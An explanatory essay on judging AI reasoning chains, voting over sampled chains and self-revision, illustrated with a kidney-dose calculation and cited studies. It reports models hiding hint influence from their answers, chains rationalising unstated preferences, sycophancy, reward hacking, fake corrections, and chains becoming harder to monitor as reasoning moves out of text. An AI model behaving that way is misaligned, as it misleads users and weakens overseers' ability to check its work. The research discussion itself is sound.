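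Selection can mislead even when each piece of evidence is of good quality. Suppose ten trials have tested a useless drug, and each had a 5% chance of a favourable result through luck. If a model cites one trial at random, it will cite a favourable one 5% of the time, but if it looks for the most favourable trial, it will find at least one success about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In both cases the reader sees a real trial, accurately quoted, and can't tell how strong the evidence is without knowing how the model picked it.

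GPT-5.2's answer about the swerving car fails in the same way. The model seems to have chosen the principle "Do not take active measures when the numbers are equal" to fit a preference that it didn't state. This becomes visible only in the second case. The principle itself is respectable, and a philosopher could examine it and accept the decision.

When a model may have shown only some of the evidence, a reader can often fix the problem by requiring one more premise about how the evidence was selected. For example, "the creatinine is 1.3" becomes "the most recent creatinine is 1.3", which the pharmacist can check against the record. "This trial found a benefit" becomes "these are all the randomized trials of the drug since 2015", which someone can test by repeating the search. The reader can then check the argument without knowing how the model produced it, but this takes more work, because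 the pharmacist now has to look through the record for results the model did not show. When nobody can state or test such a premise, as with a judgment drawn from hundreds of pages of notes, the reader has to rely on the model's selection, and evidence about whether the written reasoning produced the answer becomes relevant again.

### Summaries, and models that reason partly without text

Many outside checkers never see the raw chain, so they may miss the admissions that the hint tests count. Young searched the models' chains and their user-facing answers separately for hint-related words, which appeared in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but brevity may explain much of the gap, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly everything. Either way,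 a user who read only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint. A summary of the chain may preserve more, but it adds another step at which a model can leave things out.

Hidden chains also limit the tests that outsiders can run. Han and colleagues could not use their standard method on commercial models because these systems often block edits to the chain. When they put the flawed reasoning in the conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as the user's text. Han's rates, like Young's, therefore describe open models, while most professionals use commercial ones.

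The written chain may also be starting to show less of a model's thinking. *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (The Information, September 1, 2026) reported that a technique used in OpenAI's Astra improves the model's performance but reveals less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, lets a model do more computation internally before it has to write anything (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, feared that the natural next step was a model that reasons almost entirely without text.

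OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little in a single step. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its work on hard problems. Pachocki has also said that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). But OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's chains reveal less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models did.

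Recurrent depth is only part of the cause. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models also get better at reasoning without a chain as their basic ability to predict text improves. OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the same link. A problem that required written steps for one model may not require them for the next, and that requirement is the only thing that reliably puts a model on the first route.

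As more of the work happens outside the written chain, the chain becomes a less complete record of what influenced the answer, but it need not become a worse argument. A model that works out the dose internally can still write out the formula, the four values and the threshold for the pharmacist, who can check them as before.

An outside checker can still test for hidden influences by changing the facts and comparing the answers, which requires no access to the chain. The pharmacist could enter the same patient as a man. The estimated clearance rises from 28 to 33, so the recommendation should change from the reduced dose to the standard one. If the recommendation stays the same, the displayed calculation did not determine at least one of the two answers.

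## What agreement among several reasoning chains shows

A model's output varies from run to run because the model chooses each next piece of text partly at random. A hospital can put the same question to a model twenty times and compare the reasoning chains. If all twenty chains recommend the standard dose, the recommendation seems much safer than if only one chain had produced it, but how much safer it is depends on why the chains agree.

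Besides coherence within one chain and agreement between chains, there is a third kind of consistency, between the answers to related questions. Suppose a model always leaves out the 0.85 when it calculates a woman's clearance:

| Check | What it compares | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | The lines of one chain with each other | Passes |
| Agreement across samples | The answers of several chains to the same question | Passes |
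| Consistency across altered questions | The answers to questions that should have related answers | Fails: it gives 33 for the woman and 33 for a man with the same values |

Comparing lines and counting votes require no medical knowledge. The test with the altered patient exposes the fault only because its designer knew that the estimate should differ between the sexes.

### Voting over chains

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the voting method. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

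1. Prompt the model to reason step by step.
2. Sample several chains, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Take the final answer from each chain and ignore the rest of the text.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

The method assumes that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even by different routes, while mistaken chains tend to reach different answers. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. When Google's PaLM model always chose the most likely next piece of text, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain computed 60 − 20 − 15 and another computed 45 − 20, and both reached the correct answer of 25.

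With 40 chains per question, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining everyday facts. These gains are now mostly of historical interest, since recent models solve nearly all grade-school problems in one attempt. Wang, Wei and colleagues also found that answers with more votes were more often right, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

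The vote counts only final answers, so a chain can add support for the right answer even when its reasoning is wrong. Suppose one chain omits the 0.85 and also uses the wrong weight for the woman, 50 kg. It gets 3,000 / 108, or 27.8, and recommends the reduced dose, so the vote counts it toward the correct recommendation despite both errors. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as a number or an option letter, which rules out most treatment plans and legal opinions unless someone first defines when two of them agree.

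### The arithmetic of five votes

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs the reduced dose, and five chains that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever three, four or five chains are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

All five chains are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 98.6% of the time.

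Now suppose that in 20% of cases the chains share one mistake and are all wrong, and that in the other 80% each is independently right 87.5% of the time. A single chain is still right 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.875), so nobody could tell the two situations apart by testing single chains. The votes come out very differently:

| | Independent errors | One shared mistake in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
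| A single chain is right | 70% | 70% |
| The majority of five is right | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| Limit as the number of chains grows | 100% | 80% |
| All five chains agree | 17% | 61% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 98.6% | 67.2% |

With the shared mistake, unanimity is much more common and is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. A unanimous answer is slightly less reliable than a single chain's answer, and adding chains makes it even less reliable. If twenty chains all agree, they are right only about 22% of the time, because twenty chains rarely all avoid random slips, whereas the shared mistake always produces twenty identical answers. The 22% figure assumes that chains never slip away from the shared mistake. If they slipped away from it as often as from the right answer, a unanimous answer would be right about 80% of the time, however many chains there were.

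Suppose the model in the kidney example always omits the factor of 0.85, and 20% of the patients are women like the 80-year-old, whose clearance is below 30 with the factor and above 30 without it. For everyone else, the omission doesn't change the dose, and the chains give a wrong dose only through occasional other slips. A unanimous recommendation is then right more than 99.9% of the time for the other patients and never for these women. The 67.2% is an average over these two groups. A pharmacist can tell them apart in a few seconds by checking for a woman with a displayed clearance between 30 and about 35, which is more informative than any number of additional votes.

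### What the jury theorem requires

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote between two options becomes more reliable as voters are added, and approaches certainty, if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this argument for sampling chains and adds that even a model that is right only 30% of the time can win the vote if its wrong answers are diverse. This is correct, but with many possible answers, the vote converges on the one the model gives most often. If the other 70% of chains are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 7% and the right answer wins. But if 40% of chains give the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and sampling more chains makes this result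 more certain.

The chains are independent in one sense, since the program draws each one without using the others. But voting also requires the model to have a better than one-half chance of being right on the question being asked, and this condition usually fails. An average accuracy of 70% over many questions doesn't show that it holds. The model might have a 70% chance on every question, in which case voting helps greatly, or it might always get the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, in which case voting does nothing. When the chains share a mistake, the model's chance of being right on that question is close to zero.

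Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes things worse. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions 64 times. Compared with a single attempt, voting over the 64 answers lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet overall accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the chance of a right answer rose by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points on a few questions.

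A model that is right a third of the time on questions with four options often prefers a wrong option, and voting then discards the right answers it occasionally gives, which makes these rates less surprising. Stronger models prefer a wrong option on fewer questions. Bahuguna's results are more worrying for anyone who wants to use agreement as a confidence score. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

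### When coherence makes a story more likely

Philosophers have studied the same problem with witnesses. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story highly probable. Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) examines the conditions this requires. Each witness must have some credibility alone, and the reports must be independent of each other given the facts.

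Let *L* be how many times more likely a witness is to give a report if it is true than if it is false. Under these conditions, *n* agreeing reports multiply the odds in favour of the story by *Lⁿ*. If *L* is 2, five witnesses multiply the odds by 32, but if four of them merely repeat the first, the odds only double. If *L* is 1, the odds stay the same however many witnesses agree.

When chains agree on specific details, coincidence is a less likely explanation, because independent errors rarely match that closely. Twenty chains could recommend the standard dose for many different reasons, but they are unlikely to all reach 33.3 mL/min through unrelated errors. They could still share the same error, since a formula learned without the factor for women would lead every chain to 33.3.

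Coherence among different statements is harder to interpret than several reports of the same one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), considered a story made of *n* statements, each reported by a different witness. The witnesses are independent, equally reliable, and neither perfect nor useless. Write *aᵢ* for the probability, before anyone testifies, that exactly *i* of the statements are false. Write *x* for how likely a witness is to affirm a false statement relative to a true one. After all the witnesses have testified, the probability that the whole story is true is

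*a₀* / (*a₀* + *a₁x* + *a₂x²* + … + *aₙxⁿ*)

Two stories of three statements each start with a 10% chance of being entirely true. In story A, there is a 20% chance that exactly one statement is false and a 70% chance that all three are. In story B, there is a 90% chance that exactly two are false. If the witnesses are poor (*x* = 0.5), their testimony raises the chance that A is entirely true to 35%, and the chance for B to 31%. If they are good (*x* = 0.1), the chances rise to 83% for A and 92% for B.

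Which story is more probable therefore depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that no measure of coherence based only on how the statements fit together can always rank the more probable story first, even when both stories start out equally likely. Olsson proved a similar impossibility result. Bovens and Hartmann also worked out which pairs of stories can still be ranked.

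A single chain of thought does not even meet the conditions of these theorems. The same model writes every line with the earlier lines as input, so the lines are more like statements from one witness than from several. If the first line contains the wrong formula, the later lines will be consistent with it. Coherence within a chain is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, although a contradiction still shows that something is wrong.

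### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They call an error self-consistent if the model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning in its default response and in all of 15 random samples. Larger models made about as many of these errors as smaller models, or slightly more, but far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample. Voting can therefore correct a smaller share of the mistakes that larger models make.

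Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It fails on self-consistent errors largely by definition, since fifteen identical answers contain no disagreement to measure. Methods that don't count votes also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.76 on varying errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones, while a small classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.92 and 0.79.

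The remedy uses a second model, which reads the first model's answer. Another classifier, trained on the second model's internal states, estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' estimates. This raised the result for Llama from 0.79 to 0.87. Of four second models compared, a large one from a different family worked best.

The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Suppose a model's settled answer is wrong on 20% of questions, and a second model repeats 9.6% of those errors and agrees with 80% of the right answers. The two models then agree on about 66% of the questions, and their shared answer is right 97% of the time. The first model is right on slightly less than half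 of the other 34%, so a professional should check those answers first.

This example is optimistic. The 9.6% comes from one pair of models and leaves out questions on which Llama made Qwen's error only some of the time. Models also learn from many of the same web pages, so a formula that often appears online without its factor for women could mislead both. And the classifiers need access to a model's internal states and a supply of questions with known answers, and a pharmacist has neither. Anyone can try a cruder version of the idea by asking a second model the same question.

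Reasoning models make fewer errors, but the errors they make are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about it. Each version answered every problem eight times. For a problem with *n* wrong answers, of which *nₐ* give the particular answer *a*, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

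*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

If three of five wrong answers are identical and the other two are unique, *C* is 6/20, or 0.3. Turning on reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. On one set of competition mathematics problems, *C* rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model.

This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting achieved about a quarter of the improvement still available on those mathematics problems, whether or not the models reasoned. An answer from a reasoning model is more likely to be right, but if it is wrong, asking again is more likely to produce the same wrong answer.

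Giving more weight to confident chains doesn't solve the problem. Althoubi tested seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

### Voting does not make chains more faithful

If chains that rationalize a guess tended to disagree with each other, a vote could in principle favour chains that report what produced their answers. Mehta (2026) tested for this effect in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* Four models each solved 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 chains. Mehta also asked each model to answer without reasoning, and counted a chain as faithful if its answer differed from that immediate answer, on the theory that the reasoning must then have changed the answer.

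| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta's design can't support the conclusion that the effect of voting depends on the model and that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains. Mehta scored each chain separately, and the model writes each one without knowing whether there will be others, so drawing more chains should make the average more precise but not raise or lower it. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 and back to 0.66 therefore points to a fault in the experiment. The program may sometimes have failed to read Claude's immediate answer, which could make an ordinary chain look faithful. Some of Claude's results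 also seem to be missing, since 74.3% is not a possible score on 100 problems.

Another flaw in the measure is that it counts a chain as unfaithful when the model can solve an easy problem at once and then writes out a correct solution, but as faithful when the chain introduces a mistake that changes the answer. A better experiment would compare the chains whose answers won each vote with those whose answers lost, by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

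Mehta's figures are more useful for judging how voting affects accuracy. For GPT-5.2, the vote over 20 chains was right on 18 of the 22 problems the single chain got wrong, but wrong on 10 of the 78 it got right, a net gain of eight. Reporting only the net gain would hide the ten new errors. For methods that overrule a majority answer, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting both corrected errors, which it calls rescues, and new errors, which it calls regressions. Some rescues and regressions will be due to chance, because a single chain can also be right or wrong by luck.

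### Consistency tests without an answer key

Checking answers for consistency is most useful when nobody knows the right answer. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so if a model contradicts itself on 10% of question pairs, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. Answers that don't contradict each other can still be wrong.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to tasks where people can't easily judge the answers. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. People can see that something is wrong in these cases without knowing the best move or the right bail decision.

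Altering a question can also show that samples agree for the wrong reason. In a 2026 study that Althoubi summarizes, Ding shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions, which shouldn't affect which answer is right. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so the samples had partly been agreeing on a position in the list. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. These numbers are only a rough guide, because they came from students' coursework that did not record the exact model versions.

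In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models for self-consistency. They use the term more broadly than Wang, Wei and colleagues, to cover relations between a model's answers to different questions. Ordinary training evaluates each answer separately, which they argue hides some faults. For example, a model that agrees with whatever the user believes may give a reasonable-looking answer every time, and the problem appears only when its answers to the same question from users with opposite beliefs are compared.

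Their proposal adds a term to the usual training objective:

ordinary objective + λ × E[φ]

Here φ is 0 when the answers to a group of related questions are consistent and −1 when they aren't, E[φ] is its average, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. Some relations require the answer to stay the same, for instance when only the wording of the question changes, while others require it to change in a specific way. For the kidney formula, φ could be 0 if the woman's estimated clearance is 0.85 times that of a man with the same values, and −1 otherwise.

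Pres and colleagues' best argument is that specifying how two answers should relate is often easier than specifying either answer, and a language model can often judge whether two answers conflict even if it can't reliably produce the right one. This makes training possible where expert-written answers are scarce. They don't want perfectly consistent models. They accept that a model could satisfy the consistency condition φ in useless ways, such as by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would keep the ordinary training objective alongside the new one. They also acknowledge that training for consistency could make models rigid on tasks where the answer should depend on context. When people judge whether an explanation fits a model's behaviour, the training may also reward explanations that are merely persuasive.

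The same limit applies to training as to testing. A model that learned (150 − age) instead of (140 − age) would still give the woman 0.85 times the man's clearance, and φ would be 0. Catching that error would require a different pair of questions or an outside source for the formula.

Consistency training can also entrench a model's faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute deliberately trained faults into open models, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied seven consistency methods to them. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. Two of them reduced it in 80% of runs. But sycophancy, the tendency to confirm what the user believes, usually got worse. None of the methods reduced it in more than 42% of runs.

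In the sycophancy test, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6), and the model failed if it agreed. Africa and Mani's explanation is that pressure towards consistency removes behaviour that changes with small changes in the input and strengthens behaviour that is stable. They proved a simple version of this, showing that generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score makes a fault more common when higher-scoring outputs are more often faulty, and less common when the reverse is true. In their experiments, however, much of the reduction in the less stable faults came from retraining the models on their own outputs, even without selection.

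The faults were artificial and the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Still, the result is a problem for Pres and colleagues, who cite it themselves. One of the seven methods trained models to answer the same way with and without the user's suggestion, which is similar to the remedy they recommend. It too made sycophancy worse more often than better.

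### What disagreement tells a reader

Disagreement between chains can be more useful than agreement to a person checking an answer. If 14 of 20 chains recommend the standard dose and 6 recommend the reduced one, at least 6 are wrong. The vote discards the minority answer, but the pharmacist would rather know why the chains disagree.

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a method for raising error verifiability, called reflect-and-rephrase. A model first compares the justification with several alternative attempts at the same question and notes where they diverge. It then rewrites the justification so that the conflicts appear as explicit doubts, without changing the answer. The table compares its effect on the balanced score with that of the outside fact-check by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they tried only on factual questions:

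| Model that wrote the answers | Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GSM8K | MMLU (exam questions) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conflicts exposed | +0.040 | +0.027 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | Conflicts exposed | +0.024 | +0.048 | 0.000 | −0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Conflicts exposed | +0.061 | +0.083 | +0.006 | −0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Outside fact-check | – | – | +0.086 | +0.069 |
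| Tulu 3.1 8B | Outside fact-check | – | – | +0.066 | +0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Outside fact-check | – | – | +0.045 | +0.026 |

Exposing conflicts helped in all six mathematics comparisons, mostly by making wrong answers easier to recognize. On factual questions, it had little effect or made things worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a conflict in a calculation points to a step the reader can redo, whereas a conflict between facts leaves the reader with two claims to look up. Repeated mistakes may also contribute, since TruthfulQA consists of questions that people and models often get wrong in the same way. When all the attempts contain the same misconception, comparing them reveals no conflict and may make the answer look better supported.

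Outside fact-checking helped in all six factual comparisons, but it used a model far stronger than the ones it checked. The other method used Tulu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to compare the attempts. Some of the advantage of fact-checking therefore comes from the stronger model's broader knowledge. AI raters, not people, judged the results of both methods.

How a product displays disagreement probably also matters. Lim and colleagues' readers found fewer planted errors in a majority chain shown with its agreement score than in plain step-by-step text. A score of 14 out of 20 doesn't show a reader where to look. The tone of the minority chains won't help either, because in Bahuguna's experiment the model was just as confident in its answers in samples that disagreed with the majority. In half of those samples, it rated its chosen option more than 700 million times as likely as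 the next best. Showing the first line where the chains differ does help, for example "14 attempts stop at 33, and 6 multiply by 0.85 because the patient is a woman". A pharmacist can then use the formula to settle the question, regardless of the vote.

A rare chain with the right reason can therefore be useful even though it would lose a vote. Suppose the model includes the factor for women in only one chain out of ten. The chance that at least one chain includes it is 41% with five chains and 88% with twenty. With more chains, the majority becomes almost certain to recommend the wrong dose, but a reader who sees the conflicts also becomes more likely to find the correction. If the model never includes the factor, drawing more chains will not reveal the omission, and the correction has to come from a different model, a person or the formula itself.

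## What a model's revision of its own reasoning adds

A fresh chain starts from the question alone, but a model that revises also has its earlier attempt as input. It can check the lines for consistency, redo the arithmetic and look for omissions. Whether this finds an error depends largely on what the model has on the second pass that it lacked on the first.

### Draft, criticism, rewriting

The simplest kind of self-revision uses separate prompts:

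1. The model writes a draft answer with its reasoning.
2. A second prompt gives the model the question and the draft, and asks for criticism.
3. A third prompt adds the criticism and asks for a new version.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the criticism finds no fault or the program reaches a set limit.

Many systems merge steps 2 and 3 into one request to reconsider. Reasoning models do something similar unprompted, inside one long chain, often after the word "Wait". In that case, nothing marks where the draft ends and the criticism begins.

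Suppose the model's draft gives the 80-year-old woman a clearance of 33 and the standard dose. Several things could enter before the rewrite:

| New information | Example | Can it expose the missing 0.85? |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Check your work" | Only if the model has learned the factor and failed to use it |
| A verdict | A grader with an answer key marks the dose wrong | It shows that there is an error, but not where |
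| A tool result | A calculator divides 3,600 by 108 | No, it confirms the 33 |
| A source | The published formula | Yes, if the model compares it with the draft |
| Another model's judgment | A second model reads the chain | Yes, if that model knows the factor and looks for it |

A model can improve its reasoning by revising it, even without new information. It may know a fact that it didn't use the first time, and redoing a division can expose a slip. But a model that has learned the wrong formula will check its work against the same wrong formula. If its division was already right, a calculator will confirm the division but won't show that the formula is wrong.

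### The early claims and the 2023 finding

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model writes feedback on its own output and uses it to revise. In Reflexion, from Shinn and colleagues, a model criticizes its failed attempts and tries again. Both papers reported improvements. But retrying only failed attempts requires a way to identify them, and *What Am I Missing?* (2026) points out that methods of this kind relied on correctness labels or known answers. With an answer key, the model retries only when it is wrong, so a retry cannot spoil a right answer. A hospital using a model on a new patient would not have that protection, because the correct answer is not yet known.

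Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to repair their own reasoning reliably without informative outside signals, according to the summary in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). Reconsidering could even lower accuracy. Tyen and colleagues then studied finding mistakes separately from fixing them. A model that can fix a mistake once someone points it out may still be unable to find it.

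Many open models still become less accurate when they revise their own answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) showed 29 of them their own answers and asked them to reconsider, without providing new evidence. The questions came from GSM8K, from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and from Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

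Zhang's accounting explains why good models have the most to lose. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

Suppose revision makes 2% of a model's right answers wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy improves if it corrects more than 2% of its errors, but one that starts at 95% has to correct more than 38%. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell because it corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159.

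The average can also hide many correct answers that became wrong after revision. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The 17.4% is suspiciously low, since Tulu 3.1, which has the same base model, scored 88.2% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The second pass may mostly have given Llama another chance to produce an answer that the scoring program could read.

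The wording of the request matters too. Zhang had 11 models reconsider the same BoolQ answers under five instructions, all of which lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction did the least harm, and the ones that pushed harder for a change turned more correct answers wrong than the reverse. A doctor who types "Are you sure?" is making a similar request, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

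Better models may also make errors that are harder for them to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, compared three older models. The DeepSeek model was the most accurate, at 94%, but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude. The gap is uncertain because such an accurate model leaves few errors to study (on 500 problems, 16.7% would be five out of 30). Li also found that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors, while Claude detected only 10.1%. Claude corrected more errors than it detected, which suggests that some of its corrections were new attempts that came out right. When Li gave these two models their own guesses about where the error was, both corrected fewer errors.

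### Reasoning models that interrupt themselves

Since 2024, reinforcement learning has changed how models revise their reasoning, because rewarding correct final answers can strengthen a habit of rechecking earlier steps. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model highlighted passages in which the model interrupts its reasoning with "Wait" and re-evaluates it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that reasoning models, unlike standard ones, question earlier steps even when there is no visible error. Some of the chains they question are already correct. Other researchers, including Kumar and colleagues, have used reinforcement learning to train self-correction directly.

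Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much this checking contributes. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight open reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another model marked each point where a chain reached a possible final answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such point as reflection. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens (the small pieces of text that models write) and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

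The 90% is partly expected, because checking a right answer should confirm it. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrects matters more. If its first answers are right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means that reflection corrected about one error in nine, after subtracting the right answers it changed to wrong ones. Kang and colleagues' method treats corrections made before the first answer as part of the first try, so their figures cover only the checking done after that answer.

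Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the reverse of what a careful person would do.

Models that reflect a lot tend to be accurate, and this may be mostly because training on reflection improves their first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning chains cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on the chains with the most reflection were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the chains with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra passages show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

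Models are less often right when they abruptly abandon one approach for another. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found such changes in 6.3% of more than a million chains, mostly from small models. On mathematics problems, their smallest model was right in 14.4% of the chains with such a change and 32.7% of those without. Part of this gap arises because hard problems cause both changes of approach and wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8.

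Prompting the same small model to reconsider worked better. A second pass, with an added cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", raised its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong, which is about 23% of the wrong answers and about 23% of the right ones. Accuracy rose because the model had about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. By Zhang's formula, a model that was right 90% of the time would lose about 18 points at the same rates. A stronger model would presumably make fewer right answers wrong, but the gain of 8 points doesn't show that this model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

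### Real corrections and fake ones

A chain can announce a correction without making one. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that often writes one solution and then tries alternatives before answering. They inserted prompts into its chains signalling that an earlier step was wrong, and sorted what the model did next:

| Response to the signal | During the first solution | During later solutions |
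|---|---|---|
| True correction: finds and fixes the error | 67.1% | 4.7% (derived) |
| Fake correction: edits the text but keeps the faulty logic | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal: denies the error or leaves it | 0.5% | 31.1% |

In the kidney example, a model making a fake correction might write "I should account for the patient's sex" and then compare the same 33 with the label's 30. A pharmacist skimming the chain would see that sentence and might assume the number accounts for sex. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the model made real corrections mostly while still working on its first solution. Once it had finished one, it seldom changed more than the wording.

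Jiang and colleagues also conclude that later solutions do more harm than good. On a set of competition problems, excluding cases where both solutions were right, Qwen3-32B went from a right first solution to a wrong later one in 13.0% of cases and from wrong to right in 7.1%. Kang and colleagues found a small gain. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues looked at the model's final answer, while Jiang and colleagues looked at the later solutions themselves. A model can write a bad alternative and still return to its first answer.

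*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, hardly ever fixed an answer by double-checking it in the reasoning chains it studied. R1 corrected five wrong answers, all for formatting. QwQ corrected none and made three right answers wrong. In most of these checks, the models repeated their earlier reasoning without examining where it might have failed.

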